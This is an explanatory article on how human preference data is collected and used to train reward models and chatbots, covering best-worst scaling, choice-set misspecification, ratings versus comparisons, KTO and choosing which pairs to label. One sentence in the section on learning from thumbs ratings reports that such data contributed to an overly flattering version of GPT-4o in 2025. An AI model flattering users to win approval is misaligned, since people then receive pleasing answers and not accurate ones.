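Best-worst scaling asks annotators to pick only the best and worst items in a set. According to *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), Louviere developed it in 1991 from work that Marley and Luce did in the 1960s. If an annotator picks A as the best of the four messages and D as the worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown. The annotator doesn't have to choose between those two, which are often the hardest to tell apart.

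Researchers who want a score for each item can calculate it by counting. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) gives the formula:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

A message that appears in eight sets, comes out best in four and worst in one would score (4 − 1)/8 = 0.375, on a scale from −1 to 1. In earlier experiments, 1.5 to 2 sets per item were enough for reliable scores. For 1,000 messages, that means 1,500 to 2,000 sets of four, with each message appearing six to eight times. Comparing every pair of messages would take 499,500 comparisons.

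*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) directly compares best-worst scaling with a rating scale on terms that express positive or negative feeling. With the same total number of annotations for each format, the rankings from two groups of annotators agreed significantly more closely under best-worst scaling.

This is good evidence that the format gives repeatable results for items short enough to take in at a glance. The test doesn't show whether the advantage holds for four long chatbot answers, which take much more reading. Agreement between groups also doesn't establish fidelity, since both may miss the same flaw.

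Another drawback of the counting formula for training chatbots is that a message's score depends on the messages shown beside it, so a mediocre message will score well if the others happen to be poor. With 1,000 items in random sets, this partly evens out. A developer with only four answers to each prompt can't rely on that, but can still train a reward model on the five settled pairs.

### Judging groups of clips

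*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a format in which users compare two groups of clips with a single judgement. The software sorts clips of a simulated robot by similarity and displays them in a circular chart, with single clips as small segments near the centre and groups as larger segments further out. The user selects two groups, watches the videos side by side, removes any clip that doesn't belong, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. The software also suggests groups to compare.

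A verdict between a group of eight clips and a group of five could produce 40 pairs, by pairing every clip in one group with every clip in the other. Kompatscher and colleagues tried this, but the resulting policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. They settled on drawing only as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, eight in this case, with every clip appearing at least once.

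Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used both this interface and ordinary pairwise comparison to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to move to the right. They gave feedback with each interface for 21 minutes, in seven three-minute rounds. The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences on average. This figure counts the pairs that the software drew from the verdicts, so it doesn't mean that people made 86.7% more decisions. A slightly smaller share of preferences contradicted the task's true score with the group interface (10.8%) than with pairwise comparison (12.8%).

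The group interface also led to a higher average true score, 1,043 compared with 648 for pairwise comparison, and produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. The study had only ten participants, and Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that the difference is statistically significant. Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and useful but harder to use. The participant who used it to produce the best policy in the study described the interface as "more cognitively demanding".

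Simulated annotators on six tasks provide clearer evidence on whether extra preferences improve policies. One compared single pairs and produced 400 preferences on average. Another compared groups that the software selected and averaged 1,209 preferences. Its policies scored 41% higher than those from single pairs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A third chose its own groups to cover the range from bad behaviour to good. It produced only 690 preferences, but its policies scored 69% higher than those from single pairs, which was a statistically significant difference.

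Kompatscher and colleagues repeated the simulation with the same number of preferences for each method. Groups selected by the software now led to significantly worse policies than single pairs. Groups that the simulated annotator chose still did better than single pairs, but the difference was no longer significant. A preference drawn from a group verdict is less useful, on average, than one from a direct comparison, unless the groups are well chosen. The simulation probably also overstates the benefit of self-chosen groups, because the simulated annotator selected them using the true rewards, while a person exploring the chart has only the videos.

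The interface works best with fewer than 200 clips per round, so it wouldn't suit the huge range of answers a language model can write. Kompatscher and colleagues suggest showing representative clips so users can see what a group contains before opening it. Users would then be doing something close to choosing among prototypes, but Kompatscher and colleagues haven't built or tested the feature.

### Choices from a set that nobody listed

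People also reveal preferences when nobody shows them a list. A tenant who deletes the invented law from Answer C before sending it has chosen that edit over many others, including no edit at all. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this idea to treat many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a set. To learn from a piece of behaviour, the system needs the set of options that the person had, and a rule that translates each option into something the system could do. Jeon and colleagues call this rule the grounding. The chance of each option then follows a version of the Luce rule:

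P(option chosen) = exp(b × reward of what it stands for) / (sum of the same quantity over every option)

The number b measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. The person chooses at random when b is zero and almost always chooses the best option when b is large.

In a comparison, the set is the two clips on the screen. Other kinds of feedback take more interpretation:

- **Switching off a robot:** The person could have switched it off or done nothing. Switching it off stands for the robot staying where it is, and doing nothing stands for the robot carrying on. The robot learns that the person preferred the former.
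- **Approval or punishment:** Approval stands for what the robot did, and punishment stands for what the person expected it to do. This makes even a thumbs down a kind of comparison, though with a behaviour that nobody may have observed.
- **An instruction:** A robot that hears "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. But someone who wanted that could have told it to stay still, so the robot can infer that the person wanted something else.
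- **The state of a room:** If people have kept a carpet spotless by walking around it, a robot can infer that it should do the same.

An unstated set of options can be far larger than any set an annotator could read. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this advantage with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. Comparing two routes that both reach the goal can teach the robot about the rug, but not whether reaching the goal is good. A demonstration can teach it both, because the person could have stopped short of the goal but didn't.

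In experiments on simple grid maps with simulated people, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations, which are in effect choices from a larger set than comparisons, narrowed down the possible rewards quickly at first but then stopped helping much. Comparisons were slower but eventually gave a more precise result. Using both gave a more precise result than demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than comparisons alone.

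The choice of feedback can itself be informative. If a person could have nudged the robot onto a better path but switched it off instead, the robot was probably doing something that a nudge wouldn't fix. A robot that treats the off switch as the person's only option would miss this.

### When the learner has the wrong set

The weakness of this approach is that the system has to guess what the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

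Freedman and colleagues sort such mistakes by how the learner's assumed set differs from the person's real one, and by whether the best option is available to the person. They tested five kinds of mistake in grid worlds where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own set, and the robot inferred rewards while assuming a different set. The researchers measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real set.

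| Where the best option was | The learner's set, compared with the person's | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Left out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Added options that the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Did both | −0.001 |
| Only in the learner's set | Added options that the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| Only in the learner's set | Did both | 2.06 |

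A negative figure means the mistake helped. This can happen because one choice is weak evidence, and a wrong assumption may accidentally move the robot's estimate closer to the true reward. The median loss was zero in every row because most mistakes weren't large enough to change what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

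The figures in the first two rows are opposite because of a general result. Suppose a person would choose the same route from either of two sets. If the person has the smaller set and the robot assumes the larger, the robot gains or loses some amount. If the person has the larger set and the robot assumes the smaller, a gain becomes an equal loss and a loss becomes an equal gain. When both arrangements are equally likely, the effects cancel out on average, though a particular robot can still lose.

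The disasters occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the learner's set. Suppose a tenant's phone loads only two messages, both full of invented laws, and the tenant picks the one with fewer. The company's faulty log lists the chosen message alongside two honest ones that never appeared on the screen, so the tenant appears to have rejected two honest messages in favour of one with invented laws. A system that learns from the log will learn to favour invented laws, although the tenant was trying to avoid them. If the log had also included the other bad message, the system would have had some evidence that the tenant preferred fewer invented laws.

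For this reason, Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a large choice set. However, adding options to the learner's set protects against a complete reversal only if the person also considered something worse than what they chose. This condition fails in their peanut example, where the robot's set contained everything the shopper noticed, but the shopper had noticed only one packet, which was the worst in the robot's set.

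A more realistic experiment produced a similar problem. The simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the route and considered only routes that finished there, all of which were long and crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It therefore misinterpreted the demonstration and lost 0.67 in true reward. The other experiments used randomly generated sets, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. None of the experiments involved real people, so the ordering of the mistakes is more informative than the exact figures.

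If the person's choice isn't in the learner's set, the learner knows that its assumption was wrong and can fall back on cautious behaviour. In the peanut example, the learner has no such evidence. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask the person which options they considered.

Even when the options are listed on a screen, an annotator may not consider them all. Suppose an annotator has nine messages to judge, reads only the first four and picks the best of those. The record implies that the chosen message is better than the other eight, but the annotator never read five of them. If the software shuffles the messages, there is a 56% chance that the best of the nine is among those five, and the reward model will then be trained to score it below the chosen message.

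## What do ratings capture that comparisons miss?

An annotator who rates an answer reads only that answer, so there is no choice set for the developer to get wrong. Ratings can also show that two answers are both bad, or that a message to a landlord is better written than a poem. But each annotator interprets the rating scale alone, and ratings often miss small differences that the same person would notice in a comparison.

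### From a score to a reward

The simplest way to train a reward model on scores is regression, which lowers the squared error of its predictions:

penalty = (score − prediction)²

If three annotators give Answer A scores of 5, 6 and 7, the prediction with the lowest total penalty is their mean, 6. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models this way on helpfulness scores from 0 to 4. Regression treats the steps on the scale as equal, but an annotator may not. The step from 1 to 2 might separate two useless messages, while the step from 5 to 6 separates a message the tenant has to edit from one that is ready to send.

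White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this assumption by treating ratings as ordered classes, such as "bad", "ok" and "good". Their reward model gives each clip of a simulated robot a total reward, which the software rescales to run from 0 to 1. Boundaries divide that range into classes, and the chance that the annotator picks a class is:

P(class) ∝ exp(−k × (R − lower boundary) × (R − upper boundary))

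Here R is the clip's rescaled reward and k measures how consistently the annotator rates. The product of the two brackets is negative only when R lies between that class's boundaries, so the class that contains R gets the highest probability. With five equally wide classes and k = 30, a clip with R = 0.5 has a 62% chance of the middle rating, a 19% chance of each neighbouring one and a 0.5% chance of each extreme.

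The software sets the class boundaries so that each class holds the share of clips that the annotator assigned to it, which means the classes can differ in width. If an annotator calls 70% of clips bad, the 70% with the lowest predicted rewards fall in the "bad" class.

This method doesn't train the reward model to separate two clips in the same class. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) points out that it pulls the predicted rewards of all the clips in a class towards the middle of the class's range. More classes would preserve more detail, but they are harder to use consistently. When one researcher on White's team rated clips of a simulated cheetah, scales with three to seven classes worked better than scales with two or eight. That test had one annotator and three runs per scale. With simulated ratings, extra classes helped on one task and hurt on another.

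### Learning from thumbs alone

Many products collect only a thumbs up or a thumbs down on a single answer, which leaves the Bradley-Terry model with no pair to work on. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train a policy directly on such signals, without a reward model. As in direct preference optimisation, an answer's implied reward, r, is how far the policy has raised its probability above the starting model's, on a logarithmic scale. The method compares r with z, an estimate of the policy's average implied reward across the answers it might give. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the formula:

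value of a thumbs up = w₁ × S(c × (r − z))

value of a thumbs down = w₂ × S(c × (z − r))

S is the logistic function that the Bradley-Terry model uses, c sets how quickly the value levels off, and the weights w₁ and w₂ let the developer count one kind of signal more heavily. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total value. Suppose z is 0.2 and the policy writes Answer A twice as often as the starting model did, so r is 0.69. With c and both weights set to 1, the value is 0.62 if the user gave a thumbs up and 0.38 if the user gave a thumbs down. Training can raise the first value by making A more common and the second by making A less common.

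KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In the formula, z is that reference point.

To compare KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into a thumbs up for the winner and a thumbs down for the loser. KTO did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even though the split discards the information about which answers were paired. It also worked on imbalanced data, matching DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good answers.

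This is good evidence that training doesn't need pairs. But real thumbs ratings differ from split comparisons, which give the better answer a thumbs up even when both are bad. Users also choose when to rate and may reward an answer for pleasing them. In 2025, thumbs data contributed to an overly flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### When both answers are bad

White and colleagues write that someone giving comparisons cannot say "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" Comparisons alone therefore don't show how far a system is from what the user wants. Developers can add an option for this case, as HelpSteer2-Preference did by letting annotators mark both responses as invalid. But a Bradley-Terry model can't use that label, and the researchers left it out of the training data.

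Ratings also measure how good an answer is, so a developer can compare answers to different prompts. On Wang and colleagues' helpfulness scale, 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful, and their regression model's predictions typically stay within that range. The rewards from their best Bradley-Terry model ran from −33.5 to about 2.7 on a standard test, and a single reward means little on its own. A developer who wants to fine-tune a model only on answers that score at least 3 can filter them with the regression model. The Bradley-Terry model can pick the best of ten answers to a prompt, but that answer may still be poor.

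The absolute level of a rating matters less for reinforcement learning, which depends only on the differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt. It is more useful for choosing training examples, finding prompts on which a system still fails, and deciding whether an answer is good enough to show to anyone.

### Two annotators with one ranking

Suppose a strict annotator and a generous one score the three messages to the landlord out of 7. Both rank A first, C second and B last.

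| Answer | Strict | Generous | Average | Strict, normalised | Generous, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −1.22 | −1.22 |

Normalising subtracts a person's mean score from each of their scores, then divides the result by the standard deviation of those scores, which measures how widely they spread. The two annotators' normalised scores are identical because the annotators differed only in how they used the scale.

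Averaging also gives the right order here, but only because both annotators scored every answer. In a large dataset, different people usually score different answers. If the strict annotator scores only A and the generous one scores only C, then A gets 4 and C gets 5. A reward model trained on these scores will score C, the letter with the invented law, higher than A, even though both annotators prefer A.

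Averaging also gives more influence to people who use more of the scale. Suppose the generous annotator had the opposite taste and gave A a 3 and B a 7. The averages would be 3.5 for A and 4.5 for B, so the annotator with the wider range would decide the result, and anyone who knew this could exaggerate their scores to gain influence. After normalising, the two opposite rankings cancel out. But normalising also erases any difference in how strongly the annotators feel, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether the wider range reflected stronger feelings or just a different use of the scale. Some researchers instead ask what people would pay for an answer.

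Normalising can also remove the information about absolute quality that made ratings worth collecting. If another annotator receives three excellent messages and rates them 7, 6 and 5, the 5 becomes −1.22, the same score as B's curt demand. Normalising is safe only when all annotators rate a similar mix of answers.

PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, shows how hard this condition is to meet. 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. This scale can record differences that a five-point scale would miss. But each person held only about five conversations and wrote their own prompts, so a low average might come from a strict rater or from someone who asked harder questions.

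The effect of differing standards also depends on how the developer assigns the work. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, simulated a search for the best items in a pool, with a different evaluator for each judgement. In one test, half the evaluators were stricter than the search method assumed and half were more lenient, yet the results were not clearly worse. When the evaluator changes with each judgement, differences in strictness act like random noise and partly average out. They don't average out if one strict annotator scores every message about heating.

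### Standards that move and scales that run out

One person's scores can also change meaning over time. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two early systems that learned directly from people's scores. TAMER used a score as an estimate of an action's long-run value, while COACH used it as a judgement of how much better the action was than what the system usually did. If people score as COACH assumes, the same message will get a lower score once the chatbot has improved, and a developer who pools old and new scores will train on two different standards. White and colleagues add that tired or distracted annotators may rate inconsistently.

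A system can also improve until its outputs reach the top of the scale. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, note that the best items may all get the highest score, which is a serious problem for a system that has to choose among them. If annotators give 80% of messages a 7, in 64% of random pairs both messages will have a 7. White and colleagues see a related problem in long training runs, where nearly all the ratings may end up in the same few classes, leaving the reward model little to learn from.

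### Both formats on the same answers

Most public datasets contain ratings or comparisons but not both, so a difference between a reward model trained on ratings and one trained on comparisons may come from the responses rather than the format. Wang and colleagues collected both formats for the same responses. Annotators scored two responses to a prompt on several five-point scales, including helpfulness. They then chose the better response, with no option to declare a tie, and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

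The two formats agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one 45.5% of the time. Each annotator gave both kinds of judgement on the same pair, which probably increased the agreement. In a different experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and rankings often conflicted.

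Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, by regression | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring how strong the preference was | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with stronger preferences counting up to three times as much | 92.7 |
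| Ratings first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

One study concludes that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. Ignoring the strength of preferences hurt performance more than the choice between ratings and comparisons did. But one format was not a complete substitute for the other. In early experiments, models trained on comparisons calculated from differences in ratings were worse than models trained on comparisons collected directly.

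The gaps are small and come from a single benchmark. RewardBench also tests only whether a model can pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't measure whether ratings are comparable across prompts. And the comparisons were unusually clean, because the researchers dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, mostly in robotics and driving. The six kinds were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar actions, and comparisons between such groups. Software generated all the feedback from each task's true reward, with 10,000 clips or groups for each kind. Scoring or comparing groups generally led to the best policies, but demonstrations did better in a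 swimming task. On some tasks, every learned reward was much worse than the true one.

The simulated ratings in these error-free tests had none of the usual human problems, because one program scored every clip from 1 to 10 in even steps and never changed its standards. The software also left out comparisons between clips with nearly equal rewards, so comparisons lost some of their advantage in detecting small differences. The results show that a reward model can learn from either format when the answers are reliable, but the experiments didn't test which format people answer more reliably.

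### Ratings first, comparisons later

The main practical argument for ratings is speed. White and colleagues asked 20 people to teach simulated robots, using two-class ratings for 30 minutes and comparisons for another 30. People gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Each comparison covered two clips, however, so they judged more clips per minute when comparing, about 17. They found rating less demanding, and the resulting policies were about as good as those from comparisons, or better, though each task had only six or seven participants.

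Comparisons have the advantage among the best answers. To see why, it helps to treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary answer of borderline quality, as Fageot and colleagues do. For a thumbs up or down, the simplest version of their model is, apart from the choice of units:

P(thumbs up for A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − t)))

The threshold t is the reward of the borderline answer, and the model learns it together with the other rewards. Because ratings and comparisons depend on the same rewards, each helps interpret the other. If A has many thumbs up and people prefer E to A, the model can infer that E is also above the threshold, even if nobody has rated E.

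Suppose A's reward is 4 above the threshold and E's is 5 above. A would get a thumbs up 98.2% of the time and E 99.3% of the time. A developer would need roughly 760 ratings of each answer before the expected difference was twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out chance. In a direct comparison, people would prefer E 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons would be enough to meet the same test.

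Fageot and colleagues tested the model on 100 simulated items. Mixing ratings and comparisons brought no benefit when software chose items at random, comparisons cost no more than ratings, and every item counted equally. Mixing worked best after they made four changes: accuracy on the best items counted most, a few items were far better than the rest, comparisons cost three or eight times as much as ratings, and the first ratings determined which items to compare. In one case, the correlation between estimated and true rewards rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to more than 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well. But that budget would have paid for 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than most developers could afford.

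Goldberger and Rudi worked with much smaller budgets, enough for four ratings per item, to pick the best few items from pools of 10 to 160. Comparing random pairs at the start wastes effort because even a perfect comparison of the two worst items would do little to identify the best, whereas a few ratings can rule out most of the pool. Their method keeps a running estimate of each item's quality. At each step, it chooses the rating or comparison that should most reduce the expected harm from picking a bad item or leaving out a good one, relative to the cost of that judgement. Towards the end, it switches to whichever judgement is most likely to improve the final selection immediately.

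An early version of the method gave ratings credit for showing whether the whole pool is better or worse than expected. That information reduces uncertainty about every item but doesn't help anyone choose among them, so Goldberger and Rudi had to adjust the method to remove the credit. Knowing the overall level is useful when ratings serve as a filter, but not when the task is to pick a fixed number of winners.

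In Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, ratings were correct 75% of the time and comparisons 85% of the time. The method was not programmed to start with ratings, but in their main illustration it used most of the first half of its budget on them. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparisons, mostly between items close to the cutoff. They also measured how far the chosen items fell short of the true best ones. With ratings alone, this shortfall was between 1.3 and 16 times as large as with the full method. A simple rule that used ratings for half the budget and comparisons for the rest did worse than the full method in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%.

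Comparisons alone came much closer to matching the mixture. They did about as well when a comparison took twice as much effort as a rating, but the mixture was clearly better when a comparison took three times as much. In White and colleagues' study, a comparison took only about 1.6 times as long as a rating, so the case for mixing may be weak for short clips. For long answers, the effort depends on what the annotator has already read. Comparing two unfamiliar reports takes about twice as much reading as rating one, but comparing two that the annotator has just rated takes little extra.

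All these results come from simulated evaluators choosing from a fixed pool, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new answers. The advice to rate first fits Goldberger and Rudi's main simulations, where about half the ratings are thumbs up, so even a crude rating separates many good items from bad ones. This is compatible with Christiano's expectation that comparisons would help most early in training, because he had in mind outputs so bad that nearly all of them would get the same low score.

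## Which options should people be shown?

People can express a preference only if the options differ in the way they care about. If a chatbot writes four polite messages to a landlord, annotators can pick the best one, but they can't show that they wanted a firm one. Hiring more annotators or changing the format won't recover that preference, so developers have to choose the options as carefully as they word the question.

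### How alike are a model's answers?

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model nearly always writes secular replies, the preference data will contain almost no information about this difference.

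To find out how common the problem is, the researchers gave the same everyday prompts to people and to language models. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel recommendations, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers chose three of the answers by hand, two from opposite ends of a scale of values and one in between. The fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, where most of the researchers worked.

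The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

In all five countries, people's choices averaged close to the balanced answers, but many people leaned towards each end of each scale. The 21 language models' answers varied much less. When the models answered in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and only 41% of people had preferences within the range that the models covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other way in Hindi. An AI judge classified the models' answers, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to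 91% of the time.

Developers usually get several answers by running a model repeatedly on the same prompt. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers produced this way included an answer expressing traditional values, and only 30% included one expressing survival values. Making the model choose its words more randomly didn't reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a second of that kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%.

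They then tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn. They took prompts from the PRISM conversations and built three sets of answers to them. An AI judge chose the answers closest to a particular value, standing in for a person who held that value. The researchers used these choices to train two Llama models by four methods, and the same judge compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. A score of 50% means that training had no effect. These are the results for the larger model with direct preference optimisation:

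| Value to learn | One model, separate answers | 21 models, separate answers | One model, deliberately varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Using 21 models instead of one made little difference here. Deliberately varied answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model. The exception was when the smaller model learned survival values from examples in its prompt. It scored 43% with deliberately varied answers and 49% with answers from 21 models.

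This test shows that a consistent preference is hard to learn when the options barely differ on it. But no people took part, so it doesn't show how well the models would have learned from real annotators. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge they haven't shown that varied answers help with preferences outside these two scales.

The researchers used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Annotators chose among four answers each time, and about two-thirds of the choices were in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten annotators judged the same answers, so other researchers can study how people disagree. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices. The dataset includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. Every annotator needed some English to follow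 the instructions.

### Which question is worth asking?

A varied pool of answers contains far more pairs than developers can ask people to compare. One way to choose is to ask about the pair whose result the system is least able to predict. But the result may be unpredictable because the person has no preference between the two answers, in which case the system learns nothing from asking.

In their 2017 experiments on clips of behaviour, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on the same task and selected the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions disagreed most. If half the models predict that people will choose A and half predict B, a person's judgement will show which half is wrong. Cercola and colleagues describe this method as a crude approximation to choosing the most informative question, and note that it made results worse on some of the 2017 tasks.

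*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) uses a more exact measure, called expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the person's preferences

The second term represents how hard it is for the person to decide. The best questions therefore have answers that are hard for the system to predict but easy for the person to give.

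Even an informative answer may not change what the system does. Suppose a chatbot has to send one message for a tenant. There is a 60% chance that the tenant prefers a friendly style and a 40% chance that they prefer a firm one. A message in the preferred style is worth 8 points to the tenant, and a message in the other style is worth 4. The chatbot can ask about one of three pairs:

| Pair | Uncertainty about the answer | Information gained | Improvement in the message sent |
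|---|---|---|---|
| Two friendly drafts that differ by one word | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 points |
| A rambling draft and an insulting one | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 points |
| A friendly draft and a firm one | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits | 1.6 points |

The tenant has no preference between the first two drafts and would pick one at random. The tenant clearly prefers one of the rambling and insulting drafts, but the chatbot considers either preference equally likely. Asking would reveal the preference, but the answer wouldn't help because the chatbot wouldn't send either draft. The tenant's choice is easiest to predict for the last pair, which is also the only pair worth asking about. Without asking, the chatbot would send the friendly draft, which is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 points on average. After asking, it can always send a message worth 8.

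Selecting pairs by how much a group of reward models disagree would avoid the first pair, since the models would all predict an even split. But their predictions could still differ widely on the rambling and insulting drafts, so this method could waste a question on them.

In 2010, Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier studied recommender systems that ask people to pick a favourite product from a set. They valued each question by how much it would improve the final recommendation. They proved that when people answer without mistakes, the best set to ask about is also the best set to offer, meaning the set whose favourite is expected to be worth the most to the person. In the example, this set is the friendly draft and the firm one, because it contains a message worth 8 whichever style the tenant prefers. This also saves computing, because the best set to offer is easier to find. When people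 make mistakes, the best set to offer may not be the best question, but Viappiani and Boutilier proved limits on how much a system can lose by using it.

Cercola and colleagues combine the search for information with a preference for good options. Their method picks a candidate that may be the best according to the reward model, then chooses a rival based partly on its predicted quality and partly on how uncertain the model's prediction is about which of the two would win. In a standard mathematical optimisation problem with two variables, giving these considerations equal weight required the fewest questions. A known formula took the place of a person in that test, so the best balance for human annotators could be different.

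### Choosing between reward functions

The options don't have to be outputs. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, ask a system's designer to choose between candidate reward functions. Designers often adjust a reward by trial and error until the system behaves well in training, which doesn't guarantee that it will behave well anywhere else. Mindermann and colleagues turn these adjustments into a series of questions, which *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes step by step:

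1. The system starts with many possible true rewards and treats them as equally likely.
2. It selects a small set of candidate rewards with the highest expected information gain.
3. Planning software works out how a robot, for example, would behave in the training environment under each candidate.
4. The designer picks the candidate that best encourages the behaviour they want.
5. The system updates the probabilities of the possible true rewards and asks another question.

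The system treats the designer's choice as evidence about the true reward, so it doesn't have to adopt the chosen reward function as its goal. Suppose a designer trains a cleaning robot in a house without rugs. One candidate reward function rewards speed, and another rewards speed but penalises driving over rugs. Both produce the same behaviour in this house, so the designer's choice between them gives no evidence about whether the robot should avoid rugs. The system should stay uncertain about this and be careful when it first encounters a rug.

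The candidates can all be flawed, because a choice between two imperfect behaviours still carries information. In new test environments, this approach substantially outperformed an earlier method that learned from a single reward written by the designer. It could also infer complicated rewards by asking about simple ones, which people understand more easily.

### Which pairs should language-model developers label?

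A language-model developer may want to send thousands of pairs to annotators in one batch, before seeing any of their judgements. For this situation, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose generating a large pool of answers to each prompt and labelling only the pairs that should most improve the final policy, because generating more answers costs much less than paying people to judge them.

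They prove that for direct preference optimisation with enough data, the policy's shortfall from the best possible one depends on the choice of pairs in a simple way:

shortfall ∝ (1 / number of comparisons) × trace(I × Σ⁻¹)

Here I measures how much an error in each parameter would harm the model's behaviour, and Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each parameter. The trace sums the results over the parameters. Han and colleagues also prove that no other way of learning from the same pairs can do better on average by more than a constant factor.

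To see what the formula recommends, suppose each comparison teaches the model about either tone or length. An error about tone does four times as much harm as an equal error about length. If a share t of the comparisons are about tone, the trace is:

4/t + 1/(1 − t)

Splitting the comparisons evenly between tone and length gives 10. Using two-thirds of them for tone gives 9, the lowest possible value. Using 80% gives 10 again, because the model then learns too little about length. Tone matters four times as much as length in this example, but it should get only twice as many comparisons.

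The exact calculation requires the parameters of the best policy, which nobody knows before training. Han and colleagues use the starting model's parameters instead, because the penalty for drifting keeps the final policy fairly close to the starting one. In simulations that matched their assumptions, this shortcut did almost as well as using the true parameters, and picking pairs at random was less efficient. Picking answers in proportion to how often the starting model writes them did badly, because the most likely answers were not the most useful for training the policy. This method resembles the common practice of sampling two answers and asking which is better.

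The researchers also tested the method on real language models. In one test, they trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews from only 175 comparisons. They used the method to choose first which of 1,000 prompts to label, and then which two of eight answers to compare for each of 175 prompts. In both cases, the selected pairs gave a better balance between positive reviews and closeness to the starting model than arbitrary pairs did.

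The other test used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons, and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs for training. GPT-4.1 then judged each trained model's answers against the answers people had preferred in the original data. The model trained on selected pairs beat the original answers more often than one trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs, at all three levels of randomness used to generate answers.

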